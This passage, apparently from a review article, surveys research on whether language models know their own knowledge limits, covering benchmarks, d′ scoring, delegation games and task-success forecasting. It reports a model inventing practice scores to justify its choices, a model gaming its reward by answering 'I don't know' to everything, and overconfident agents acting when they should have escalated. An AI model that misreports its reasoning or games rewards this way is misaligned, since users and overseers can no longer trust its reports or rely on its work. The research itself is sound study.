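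Li and colleagues compare the assistant's mark to the signal animals use to tag what they produce themselves. A singing cricket, for example, uses such a signal to suppress its response to its own chirps. Only the cricket's own chirping produces this signal, whereas text that someone else writes into the assistant's turn (a prefill) also carries the assistant's label. The closest equivalent to the cricket's signal would be a check of the text against what the model had earlier intended to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* proposes such a check as a possible basis for self-recognition.

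## Can a model say which questions it is able to answer?

A model that recognises its own writing may still be unable to tell whether the writing is true. Every model has a knowledge boundary, the line between the questions it can answer correctly and those it cannot. When a model responds to a question beyond this boundary by presenting an invented answer as fact, researchers call this hallucination. A model that could identify its boundary could avoid many hallucinations by saying that it cannot answer.

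Researchers ask models about this boundary in four main ways:

- Before answering: they ask "Do you know the answer to this question?", usually in a separate conversation, and compare the reply with whether the model gets the question right.
- After answering: the model gives its answer and then a figure for how likely the answer is to be correct.
- Permission to decline: the instructions allow the model to reply "I don't know".
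- Unanswerable questions: the researchers mix in questions that nobody can answer and check whether the model expresses doubt.

These tests all rely on what the model says, while others infer its confidence from its choices. Unanswerable questions measure something different from the rest, because the right reply is the same for every model.

### Questions nobody can answer

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, introduced SelfAware, a dataset of unanswerable and answerable questions. They collected 2,858 questions from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators independently judged unanswerable. Some of these are about matters that science has not settled, such as whether we are alone in the universe, and others are about the distant future or personal taste. The researchers added 2,337 answerable questions on similar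 subjects from existing quiz datasets.

A program compared each reply with a list of sentences that express uncertainty and counted a close match as an admission of ignorance. The researchers used F1 to score how well the models identified unanswerable questions. GPT-4 scored 75.47% on a sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 84.93%.

Recognizing that nobody knows what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050 requires a model to understand the question, but not to know anything about itself. SelfAware's labels are also debatable. One question is how long 24 dollars would last someone who spends 3 or 5 dollars a week. A good reply would give both answers, eight weeks and just under five, but SelfAware labels the question unanswerable.

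The scoring can even penalize a model for recognizing what it doesn't know. GPT-4 got only 42.64% of the answerable questions right, so a question can be labelled "answerable" even if GPT-4 doesn't know the answer. A model that knew as much as GPT-4 and was perfectly aware of its gaps would admit ignorance on all 1,032 unanswerable questions, and also on about 1,340 answerable ones that it would otherwise get wrong. SelfAware would count those 1,340 admissions as mistakes and give the model an F1 of about 61%, well below GPT-4's actual score. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would get an F1 of 47%.

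Researchers still use the SelfAware dataset. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which describes a method for training models to decline questions, reports only how often a model refuses the dataset's unanswerable questions. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on that measure.

### Early evidence about a model's own gaps

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They began with multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model gave to each lettered option. The largest models were well calibrated, meaning that options they gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Calibration got noticeably worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

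For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true. The probability the model assigned to "true" distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and did so better when the model first saw several of its other attempts at the same question. However, they point out that this is a question about the world. A model can judge its own answer the same way it would judge anyone else's.

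They therefore also tried to predict success from the question alone. They added a small component to the network and trained it to estimate how often the model would answer a given question correctly. After training only on trivia questions, the component could still partly distinguish the arithmetic, coding and story-completion problems the model could solve from those it could not, though its probabilities were often inaccurate. The estimate also rose when the prompt included a helpful document or, for maths problems, a useful hint.

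This component may have learned only which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of roughly equal ability that had learned from different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. When each was instead trained on the other's successes, its predictions generalised slightly worse. The effect was small, so general difficulty may account for most of the result. The estimate also came from an added component, so it shows that the network contained useful information about its own knowledge, but not that the model would report that information when asked.

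### Willingness to claim knowledge, and ability to judge it

Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Asked beforehand whether it can answer each one, it says "yes" to 80 and gets 56 of those right. It says "no" to the other 20, of which it would get 4 right and 16 wrong. Its self-assessment is therefore right in 56 + 16 = 72 cases. But a model with the same knowledge could say "yes" every time and be right in 60 cases without any self-knowledge, so the score of 72 is only 12 above that baseline.

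It is more informative to look separately at the questions the model can answer and those it can't. This model claims 93% of what it knows (56 of 60) and 60% of what it doesn't know (24 of 40). A model that is simply more willing to claim knowledge will have higher figures for both. Ability shows up as a gap between them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's judgement from their readiness to say "yes", measures the gap as:

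d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of known questions claimed) − Φ⁻¹(share of unknown questions claimed)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 93% becomes about 1.5. The table compares the model with three others that can answer the same 60 questions.

| Model | Known questions claimed | Unknown questions claimed | Self-assessment right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
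| The example | 56 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 72 | 1.25 |
| Equally able but more cautious | 36 of 60 | About 6 of 40 | About 70 | 1.25 |
| Claims 80 questions at random | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 56 | 0 |
| Always says "yes" | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60 | Undefined |

The cautious model makes far fewer false claims than the model in the example, but only because it says "yes" less often. A model that always says "yes" shows no ability to tell the questions it can answer from those it can't, and the formula gives no value for it.

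Calibration is a separate matter, and measuring it requires the model to state its confidence. In the example, the model is right on 70% of the questions it says it can answer (56 of 80) and 20% of those it says it can't (4 of 20). If it reported 70% confidence for the first group and 20% for the second, it would be perfectly calibrated. If it reported 100% and 0%, it would separate the questions just as well but be badly calibrated, with an average error of 28 percentage points. If it reported 60% for every question, it would be perfectly calibrated but have no sensitivity, like the student who is 80% sure of every answer.

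### Asking newer models whether they know

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used this scoring on commercial models. They asked each model trivia questions with short factual answers and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew each answer. The two middle columns below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Model | Trivia answers right | Known questions claimed | Unknown questions claimed | Self-assessment right | d′ |
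|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 95% | 77% | 84.7% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 97% | 88% | 90.7% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 84% | 53% | 81.9% | 0.95 |

All three models would have scored higher on self-assessment if they had always said "yes". Gemini had the highest self-assessment score and Sonnet the lowest, but Gemini ranked last on d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. GPT 5.2 and Sonnet were about equally good at this, but Sonnet was more reluctant to say it knew an answer. When Sonnet denied knowing an answer, it went on to give the right one 82% of the time.

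Park and colleagues describe a d′ of about 1 as moderate and 2.5 or more as nearly perfect. So these models, which their developers have since replaced, had some knowledge of their own gaps but not much. Because the models answered most questions correctly, the estimates also depend on the fairly small share they got wrong.

AwarenessBench, the 15-test collection whose self-recognition task appeared earlier, also has a knowledge-boundary task. It uses much harder questions, drawn from 453 expert-level problems, mostly in science and mathematics. The model answers each problem and, in a separate dialogue, says whether it can answer correctly. Li and colleagues repeat this five times per problem and report how often the model's claim matches its actual result.

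That score mixes willingness with ability, as the 72 out of 100 did. A model that solved 30% of the problems could score 70 by always saying "no". The benchmark gives a random baseline of 20.2, but a model that answered "yes" or "no" by coin flip would be right half the time, however many problems it could solve. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only one of the 18 models to exceed 50 on every test, therefore did better than coin flipping here, but the score alone doesn't show that it could distinguish the problems it could solve from those it couldn't.

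Li and colleagues also report that even the weakest of three groups of people beat the median model on self-awareness by 50.6%. This is weak evidence about knowledge boundaries, because the human participants answered only 15 boundary questions and the researchers assumed they would score 100% on self-recognition after three people did so in a pilot.

### Why scoring by accuracy encourages guessing

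A model that can detect its own uncertainty may still answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common scoring rules encourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Training and selecting models to do well on such benchmarks therefore favours guessing, much as an exam without negative marking does.

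The remedy they propose is to penalise errors and tell the model how severely. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining earns nothing, a model with probability p of being right expects to score:

p − k(1 − p)

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining scores zero, the model should answer only when its probability of being correct, p, exceeds k / (1 + k). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. Unless the instructions include the penalty, the model has no basis for setting this threshold.

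The argument explains why a model might not express its uncertainty, but penalties only help if the model has some sense of which answers are doubtful. Otherwise, they would tend to make it more cautious on every question. The argument also makes every test that permits "I don't know" harder to interpret, because a model that seldom gives that answer may lack self-knowledge or may just have learned that guessing earns a higher score.

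### Current models on a test that penalises errors

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that uses a one-point penalty for wrong answers. The benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and originally contained 6,000 questions on 42 topics such as law, health and software. Its main score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. In the worked example, if the model answered only the 80 questions it claimed to know, it would get 56 right and 24 wrong, for a score of 32. If it answered all 100, it would get 60 right and 40 wrong, for a score of 20.

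Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8 and only two other models were above zero. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44, according to Artificial Analysis. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the revised test with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

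A model can raise this score by knowing more or by guessing less. When Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 13 points in 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed its score mainly to better accuracy. At launch, by contrast, Artificial Analysis (2025) had credited Anthropic's strong position to its models' low hallucination rates. The company defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly:

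hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

If the model in the worked example declined the 20 questions it denied knowing, its hallucination rate would be 24 / (24 + 20), or about 55%. This is a little lower than the 60% of unknown questions that it claims to know, because the denominator also includes the four declined questions that it could have answered.

The current leaders get their scores in very different ways. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Since its net score is 46, it must get about 22% of the questions wrong and decline or partly answer only about 10%. When it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer roughly two times in three. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%. Together with its net score, this implies that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declines or partly answers the rest. Carbon gives the right answer less often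 than Fable, but a user can rely much more on the answers it does give.

A low hallucination rate doesn't establish self-knowledge, though, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly every question. Before the revision, the lowest rate on the benchmark was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest rate, 4%, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so it correctly answers fewer than half of the questions. Accuracy alone is no better a guide. In an earlier edition, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy with 57% but third on net score with 20, so it must have answered 37% of the questions wrongly.

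To measure ability, researchers would also need to know how many of the declined questions the model could have answered. Hampton knew this about his monkeys because he gave them some tests they could not decline. If Artificial Analysis made Carbon answer every question and Carbon failed most of the ones it had declined, its decisions to decline would have been mostly right. If it answered many of them correctly, some of its reliability would come from declining questions indiscriminately.

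### A signal for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), found a mechanism inside open-weight models that affects whether they answer or decline. They examined the models' activations as they read the names of athletes, films, songs and cities. Some directions in the activations responded to names the model had learned facts about, and others responded to unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made an assistant refuse questions about famous people, while strengthening the "known" one made it invent facts about people who did not exist.

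Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model seems to decline by default. Features that stand for "can't answer" are active when someone asks a question, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognises the name and answers "basketball". It replies that it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers switched on the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

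The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question. Haiku recognised Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, but when asked to name a paper he had written, it gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Recognising his name had apparently suppressed the refusal, although the model could not recall the title of any of his papers. This may help explain hallucinations in which a model seems confident. Liu and colleagues report that researchers have found such hallucinations across models and tasks.

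Judging by familiarity with a subject is more like a psychologist expecting to be able to answer a child's question about psychology than like someone trying to recall the title of Skinner's first book. Familiarity is often a good guide to whether one knows a particular fact, but it is least reliable for obscure facts about famous people. A test that asks only about celebrities and strangers would therefore overstate how well a model knows its own gaps. A better test would ask several questions about each person and check whether the model could tell which ones it could answer.

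### Training a model to know what it knows

After testing the commercial models, Park and colleagues tried to improve self-assessment in five small open-weight models. Their method makes many copies of a model, makes small random changes to each copy's parameters, and tests the copies on pairs of questions. One question asks for a fact, and the other asks whether the model knows it. A copy gets two points if it knows the answer and says so, one point if it knows the answer but doesn't say so or if it doesn't know and admits it, and no points if it claims to know but doesn't. The method then shifts the original model's parameters towards the changes that scored best and repeats the process.

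The researchers also rewarded correct answers because, when they rewarded only the agreement between the model's answers and its self-assessments, it learned to reply "I don't know" to every factual question. This made its self-assessments easy to get right but left the model useless.

With the combined reward, d′ rose from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02, about the level of GPT 5.2 and Sonnet 4.5. Since d′ corrects for a model's overall tendency to say "yes", greater caution alone would not explain the rise. The models may have gained better information about what they know, or they may have learned to express information they already had.

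Park and colleagues' other measurements help show whether training gave the models better information or helped them express information they already had. They looked at the probability the model gave to "yes", rather than counting its "yes" and "no" answers, and calculated how often a question the model got right received a higher probability than one it got wrong. Chance would be 50%. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, the figure rose from 67% before training to 75% after. If the probabilities for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, 67% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.63, whereas the model's "yes" and "no" answers before training had a d′ of only 0.20. By this estimate, more than half of its gain came from expressing information it already had. The larger Qwen2.5 7B's answers already matched its probabilities before training, so its smaller gain must have come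 mainly from better information.

Other kinds of training can improve a model's behaviour without much improving its ability to say which questions it can answer. One method cut calibration error from 80.4% to 7.8% on the smallest model but raised d′ only to 0.43. R-Tuning, which teaches models to refuse questions outside their knowledge, did very well on its own measure of refusals, but d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24. That comparison is a little unfair to R-Tuning, since it trains a model to decline questions, not to answer a separate question about whether it knows the answer.

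### How far the gains transfer

Park and colleagues trained the models only on English trivia, then tested them on other material. The table gives d′ for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, the dataset used for training | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| FreebaseQA | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| NQ Open | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| WebQuestions | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Newly taught fictional facts | 0.20 | 0.65 |
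| Spanish | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Korean | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The gains carried over well to other sets of English questions and less well to other languages, where the model could answer only 2% to 10% of the questions. They also carried over when the researchers let the models reply "I don't know" instead of answering, an option the models did not have in training. Agreement between declining and being wrong rose from 52% to 65% for the smallest model and from 60% to 78% for the 3B model. These figures are not corrected for willingness to decline, so they are weaker evidence than d′.

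The most interesting test used fictional facts. The researchers taught the smallest model the answers to half of a set of questions about invented events, then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia. The model could not have learned from the internet which of these invented facts people tend to know, yet it still became better at telling which of the questions it could answer. But it had seen half of the questions during training and got about half of all the questions right. If these were mostly the same questions, it could have succeeded by recognising the ones it had seen before, much as Haiku recognised Karpathy's name. It would still be using information about its own history, but it would not be checking whether it could recall the answer.

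General difficulty could also explain part of the gains on ordinary trivia. Park and colleagues did not test whether another model, trained on Qwen's record of right and wrong answers, could predict Qwen's successes as well as Qwen could. Kadavath and colleagues made that kind of comparison, and their models had only a small advantage in judging themselves.

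## Does a model act on its own uncertainty when it is not asked to report it?

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025; ICLR 2026), Ackerman argues that language models are very poor subjects for self-report because they can sound introspective just by imitating human writing. He instead adapts the opt-out tests that psychologists give to animals. In his two games, a model scores better if it uses what it knows about itself, and nobody asks how confident it is.

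### The Delegate Game

Each model first answers all the questions by itself. This baseline test, like Hampton's compulsory trials, records which questions the model gets right when it has to answer. The game prompt then shows the model 50 different questions, along with its own answers and whether a teammate got each one right. Ackerman simulated the teammate, so he could set its accuracy. Finally, the model sees a new question and either answers it or passes it to the teammate. The stated goal is for the team to get as many right answers as possible.

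Suppose the model and its teammate would each get 60 of 100 questions right, and the teammate does equally well on the questions the model finds easy and hard. With perfect self-knowledge, the model answers the 60 questions it knows and delegates the other 40. The teammate gets 24 of those right, so the team scores 84. If the model instead delegates 40 questions at random, it gets 36 of the remaining 60 right and the teammate again gets 24, for a total of 60, the same as either would score alone.

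Ackerman also tried a version without a teammate, in which the model could either pass or answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong. Passing depended more than delegating had on the model's idea of what most people find hard. He had expected something like this, because a model that sees another player's results has less reason to imitate a typical person's response. When he asked the models for their confidence, their ratings usually followed such outward signs of difficulty even more closely than their choices in the game did, and followed their actual uncertainty less closely.

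### Questions that look hard

A long question full of symbols looks difficult to anyone. A model could do fairly well by delegating such questions without consulting its own uncertainty, much as the dolphin could have learned to avoid certain tones. Ackerman therefore recorded each question's subject or topic, its length and the share of its characters that weren't letters. He also used the expected type of answer for the factual questions and human difficulty ratings for the science questions.

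For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman added the model's estimate of what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer. The model chose from seven ranges, from under 5% to over 80%. He averaged the midpoints of the ranges, weighting each by the probability the model gave that range.

He then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things go together once the analysis has removed what other variables explain. With a single control, the formula is:

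r(A, C | D) = (r(A, C) − r(A, D) × r(C, D)) / √((1 − r(A, D)²)(1 − r(C, D)²))

Here A is the decision to answer, C is whether the model was right in the baseline test, and D is how easy the question looks. Suppose A and C have a correlation of 0.40, and each has a correlation of 0.50 with D. The partial correlation between A and C, controlling for D, is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.20, so how easy the question looks accounts for half of the apparent self-knowledge.

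This correction can't remove a cue that nobody measured, and it may remove some real self-knowledge, because the choices of a model that uses its own uncertainty will often match a guess about what educated people know. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) go further and argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that behaviour alone can't establish strong claims about introspection, because a model may be matching patterns in surface cues.

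### Weak signals and poor teamwork

Ackerman tested 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025 on graduate-level science questions and obscure factual questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. Many models' decisions to answer correlated with whether they had been right in the baseline test. The partial correlation never exceeded 0.3, so earlier correctness accounts for at most about 9% of the variation that the surface cues leave unexplained. Few models showed this correlation on all four sets of questions, though newer models generally did better.

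Correctness is a crude substitute for confidence, since a model can be confident but wrong. On multiple-choice questions, for models that return probabilities, Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's baseline answer. With this measure, the partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. So some models seem to act on their uncertainty, even when it poorly predicts whether they are right.

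Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team do better than the better of the two players would have alone. The gain was 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. In most other cases, the team did substantially worse than its better player would have alone.

A model can know its limits and still delegate poorly. In the worked example, the team would score 66 instead of 84 if a model with perfect self-knowledge delegated only ten questions. Several real models hardly delegated even when the teammate had answered every practice question correctly. OpenAI's models almost always tended to answer rather than delegate, which may explain GPT-5's poor result, and Ackerman suspects that this tendency came from post-training. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, his interim report on the games, says that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash instead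 delegated too much.

The models also changed their baseline answer on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer, so their uncertainty during the game may have differed from what Ackerman had measured. Several models relied on a misleading surface cue, delegating more of the questions that asked for a number although they were better than average at those.

Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices when the prompt allowed it. In one explanation it claimed to have answered 22% of the practice questions correctly, and in others 64%, apparently inventing a score to suit its decision. Ackerman designed the games to avoid this kind of confabulation.

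As in the animal tests, a strong tendency towards one answer could make a model less likely to decline, even if it isn't monitoring its uncertainty. Ackerman ran another version in which the model first decided whether to answer, then saw the question again and answered it. The effect was smaller in the models he tested this way, but most still showed it.

### Steering a model towards answering

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also compared a model's decisions with its earlier confidence, then tried to change those decisions from inside the network. They first asked GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions and recorded the probability it gave to each answer it chose. They then asked the questions again with an extra option to abstain. When GPT-4o's earlier confidence was ten percentage points higher, it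 was about 12 points less likely to abstain. Question difficulty, estimated from 20 runs with the answers in different orders, added almost nothing to the prediction once confidence was included.

But GPT-4o gained little accuracy by abstaining. It first answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. When allowed to abstain, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. If its answers had stayed the same, it would also have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined. Its token probabilities were a much better guide to which answers were right. A right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one about 90% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.9, where chance is 0.5). Some of the excess caution may have come from the prompt, which included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

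*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It finds that a model's confidence signal predicts its later decision better than it predicts whether its answer is right.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered the activations of an open-weight model, Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when steered towards high confidence. However, they found the steering direction by comparing questions on which Gemma strongly preferred answering to abstaining with questions on which its preference was weaker, so the direction may represent readiness to answer as well as confidence. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to probability moving from the abstain option to the answers, but that probability is almost the same thing as the decision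 to answer or abstain.

Other evidence suggests that decisions and reports draw on some of the same information. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* describes training Llama 3.1 8B on a version of the Delegate Game, using only "answer" and "delegate" as labels. After training, the model's stated confidence matched its uncertainty about its answers more closely, although the training did not involve stating confidence.

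### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's second game tests whether a model knows what its answer would be, whereas the Delegate Game tests whether it knows that it can answer. The model sees a question from the baseline test again, with a statement that its previous answer was wrong, whether or not this is true. It doesn't see that answer and must give a different one. To do this deliberately, it has to work out what it would normally say and avoid saying it.

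Models often change their answers just because the wording of a prompt has changed. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version, which tells the model that its response "was lost in transmission" and asks it to choose again. Each model's score is the increase in changed answers over this neutral rate, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 50% in the game, its score is:

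(50 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 37.5%

Many models scored above zero, and newer and larger ones tended to do better, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. A model can also score high without self-knowledge. One that picked at random from four options would change its answer 75% of the time and, with the same neutral rate of 20%, would score about 69%.

Ackerman considered three ways to change an answer without predicting it, and tested each on the multiple-choice questions for models that return token probabilities:

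- Choosing at random: the model should then do no better than chance on questions it had originally got wrong. Every model with a raised change rate beat chance on these questions.
- Choosing something implausible: the model should then avoid the option it had ranked second in the baseline test. Most models chose that option more often than chance. In the interim report, GPT-4.1 chose it in 57% of its changed answers on science questions and 71% on factual ones, compared with the one third expected from picking among the other three options.
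- Adding noise: the model's answers should then have higher entropy in the game than in the baseline test. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 failed this check, although they passed the first two.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both sets of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, run without written reasoning, passed every check on the science questions but not on the factual ones. OpenAI's models had tended not to delegate in the other game, so the two games seem to measure different abilities, or at least favor different habits.

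A fourth possible explanation is that the model treats the message about its error as a sign that the obvious answer is wrong, and chooses the next most plausible one. It would pass all three checks without working out what it had answered. Telling the model that someone else had answered incorrectly would help to test this. If it avoided its own most likely answer just as often, the game would be measuring how it responds to hints about the question.

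### Paying for help

Delegating is free in Ackerman's game, but an agent that consults an expert or a stronger model usually has to spend time or money. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, gave seven open-weight models a choice between answering a question and paying for an expert's answer. A right answer earned one point from either source, and consulting the expert incurred a fixed fee and a charge for waiting. To maximise its expected score, a model should consult the expert when:

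a − f − w > p

Here a is the expert's accuracy, f is the fee, w is the waiting charge and p is the model's probability of being right by itself. If the model has a 60% chance of being right and the expert has an 80% chance, asking for help is worthwhile when the fee and waiting charge total 0.1 points, but not when they total 0.3. At a waiting charge of 1.5 points, asking is never worthwhile, however uncertain the model is, because even a correct expert answer leaves it with at most −0.5 points, while a wrong answer of its own scores zero.

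All seven models still asked, on between 20.8% and 94.1% of trials. In four of them, introducing a small penalty of 0.1 points made requests more common by 12 to 14 percentage points. In a wider group of 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, 16 clearly asked more than half the time at the highest penalty.

The models took some account of their uncertainty. All seven asked more often when their confidence was low, although question difficulty could account for some of this. Much of their trouble was in weighing that uncertainty against the costs. When You and colleagues supplied the probabilities and costs as numbers, the models chose the better action in only 58.5% to 69.0% of cases. When the prompt supplied both expected scores, they chose correctly in 83.4% to 99.7% of cases. The prompt's wording also affected how often they asked. When it added that the expert would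 reply after zero seconds, at no charge, five models asked more often, by up to 23 percentage points.

In another experiment, a simple rule outside the model used the model's stated confidence to choose between its answer and the expert's. The rule earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own decisions. But a rule based only on each model's overall accuracy did equally well, so the models' stated confidence in individual answers added nothing useful.

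Other researchers have models wager on their answers. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a model answers a question, then chooses whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it. Wang's *MIRROR* benchmark (2026), which is not a mirror test, combines wagering with four other measures, including declining a question and handing it to a tool. Wang tested 16 models and reports that they had some idea of their weak subjects but often failed to act on it.

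Wang gave the models their own calibration scores, which made no significant difference. An external system that restricted what they could do in their weak subjects cut the rate of confident failures from 60.0% to 14.3%. The measure makes this improvement look larger than it is, because it never counts declining or delegating as a failure.

In ordinary use, an AI agent may have to choose between making a decision itself and referring it to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compares eight models on such choices and finds large differences. Overconfident models acted when they should have asked, and underconfident ones referred decisions they could have handled.

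### Forecasting success before taking a job

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks and, in a separate conversation, to attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More generally capable Claude models did better on both measures, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

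The researchers turned off written reasoning for these short tasks because a reasoning model could solve the task and then report how it had gone. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) found this problem in mathematics, the only subject in which models had seemed to know their own abilities. The reasoning models were trying to solve the problems before rating their confidence.

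Barkan and colleagues then offered the models a series of nine contracts. Accepting one earned a dollar if the model solved the task and cost a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half. Its average profit per contract offered is:

acceptance rate × (2s − 1)

Here s is the success rate on the contracts the model accepts. A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, and one with perfect self-knowledge earns 50 cents. A model that accepts half of the contracts and completes 60% of those earns ten cents.

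The models could see the results of their earlier contracts. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became much more profitable, mainly by accepting fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve. Accepting fewer contracts helped because they could already distinguish the tasks to some extent but had been accepting too many. Declining at random would have earned nothing. The models' choices were also fairly sensible given the chances of success they stated. That may be partly because they gave an estimate with each decision and could make the two agree.

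Newer models made similar mistakes on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 software repairs. For each repair, a second agent built on the same model forecast whether the first would succeed. Before the attempt, the second agent could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it reviewed the proposed repair.

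| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished repair didn't help the models tell success from failure, and may have made them worse at it. With only 100 tasks, though, even Opus's 0.64 is not clearly above chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the model from what makes the task hard.

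They also asked for forecasts during the work. Opus's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through. The drop was slightly larger on the tasks it completed than on those it failed, so it doesn't show a growing awareness of failure.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs made its forecasts less overconfident. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its forecasts almost equally for successful and failed repairs, so it got no better at telling them apart. Gemini and Opus lowered theirs more for failed repairs, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

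*Blind Spots* (2026) reports the same overconfidence on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Each model gave its forecast after seeing only a description of the task. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, every model lowered its forecasts, but by less than its success rate fell. The models evidently recognised that the tasks were harder, as an outsider could, but underestimated the effect on their own performance.

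## Do a model's statements about itself predict its behaviour better than an outsider could?

Besides asking models whether they will succeed at a task, people ask how they would behave, such as whether they would give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer, break a company's rules or lie under pressure. Researchers can compare the reply with what the model does, but agreement alone doesn't show that the model knows itself.

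But a model's statements can match its behaviour without being evidence of privileged access. Almost any chatbot will say that it would refuse to help build a bomb, and it will refuse if someone asks. Someone who had never used that chatbot could have predicted this from knowing how AI assistants behave. Nisbett and Wilson addressed this problem by comparing people's accounts of themselves with outsiders' guesses. With language models, the outsider can be another model given a record of the first one's behaviour. Researchers can also use a generic-assistant control, in which they ask the first model the same question about AI assistants in general. A model's statements are evidence of privileged access only if they predict its behaviour better than these other answers do.

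### Learning to predict one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used another model as the outsider. They asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete a phrase such as "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They checked its prediction by giving it the phrase in a separate conversation. Asking about a property of the response prevents the model from succeeding just by completing the phrase. For other prompts, they asked whether its response would be an even number, or the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning first.

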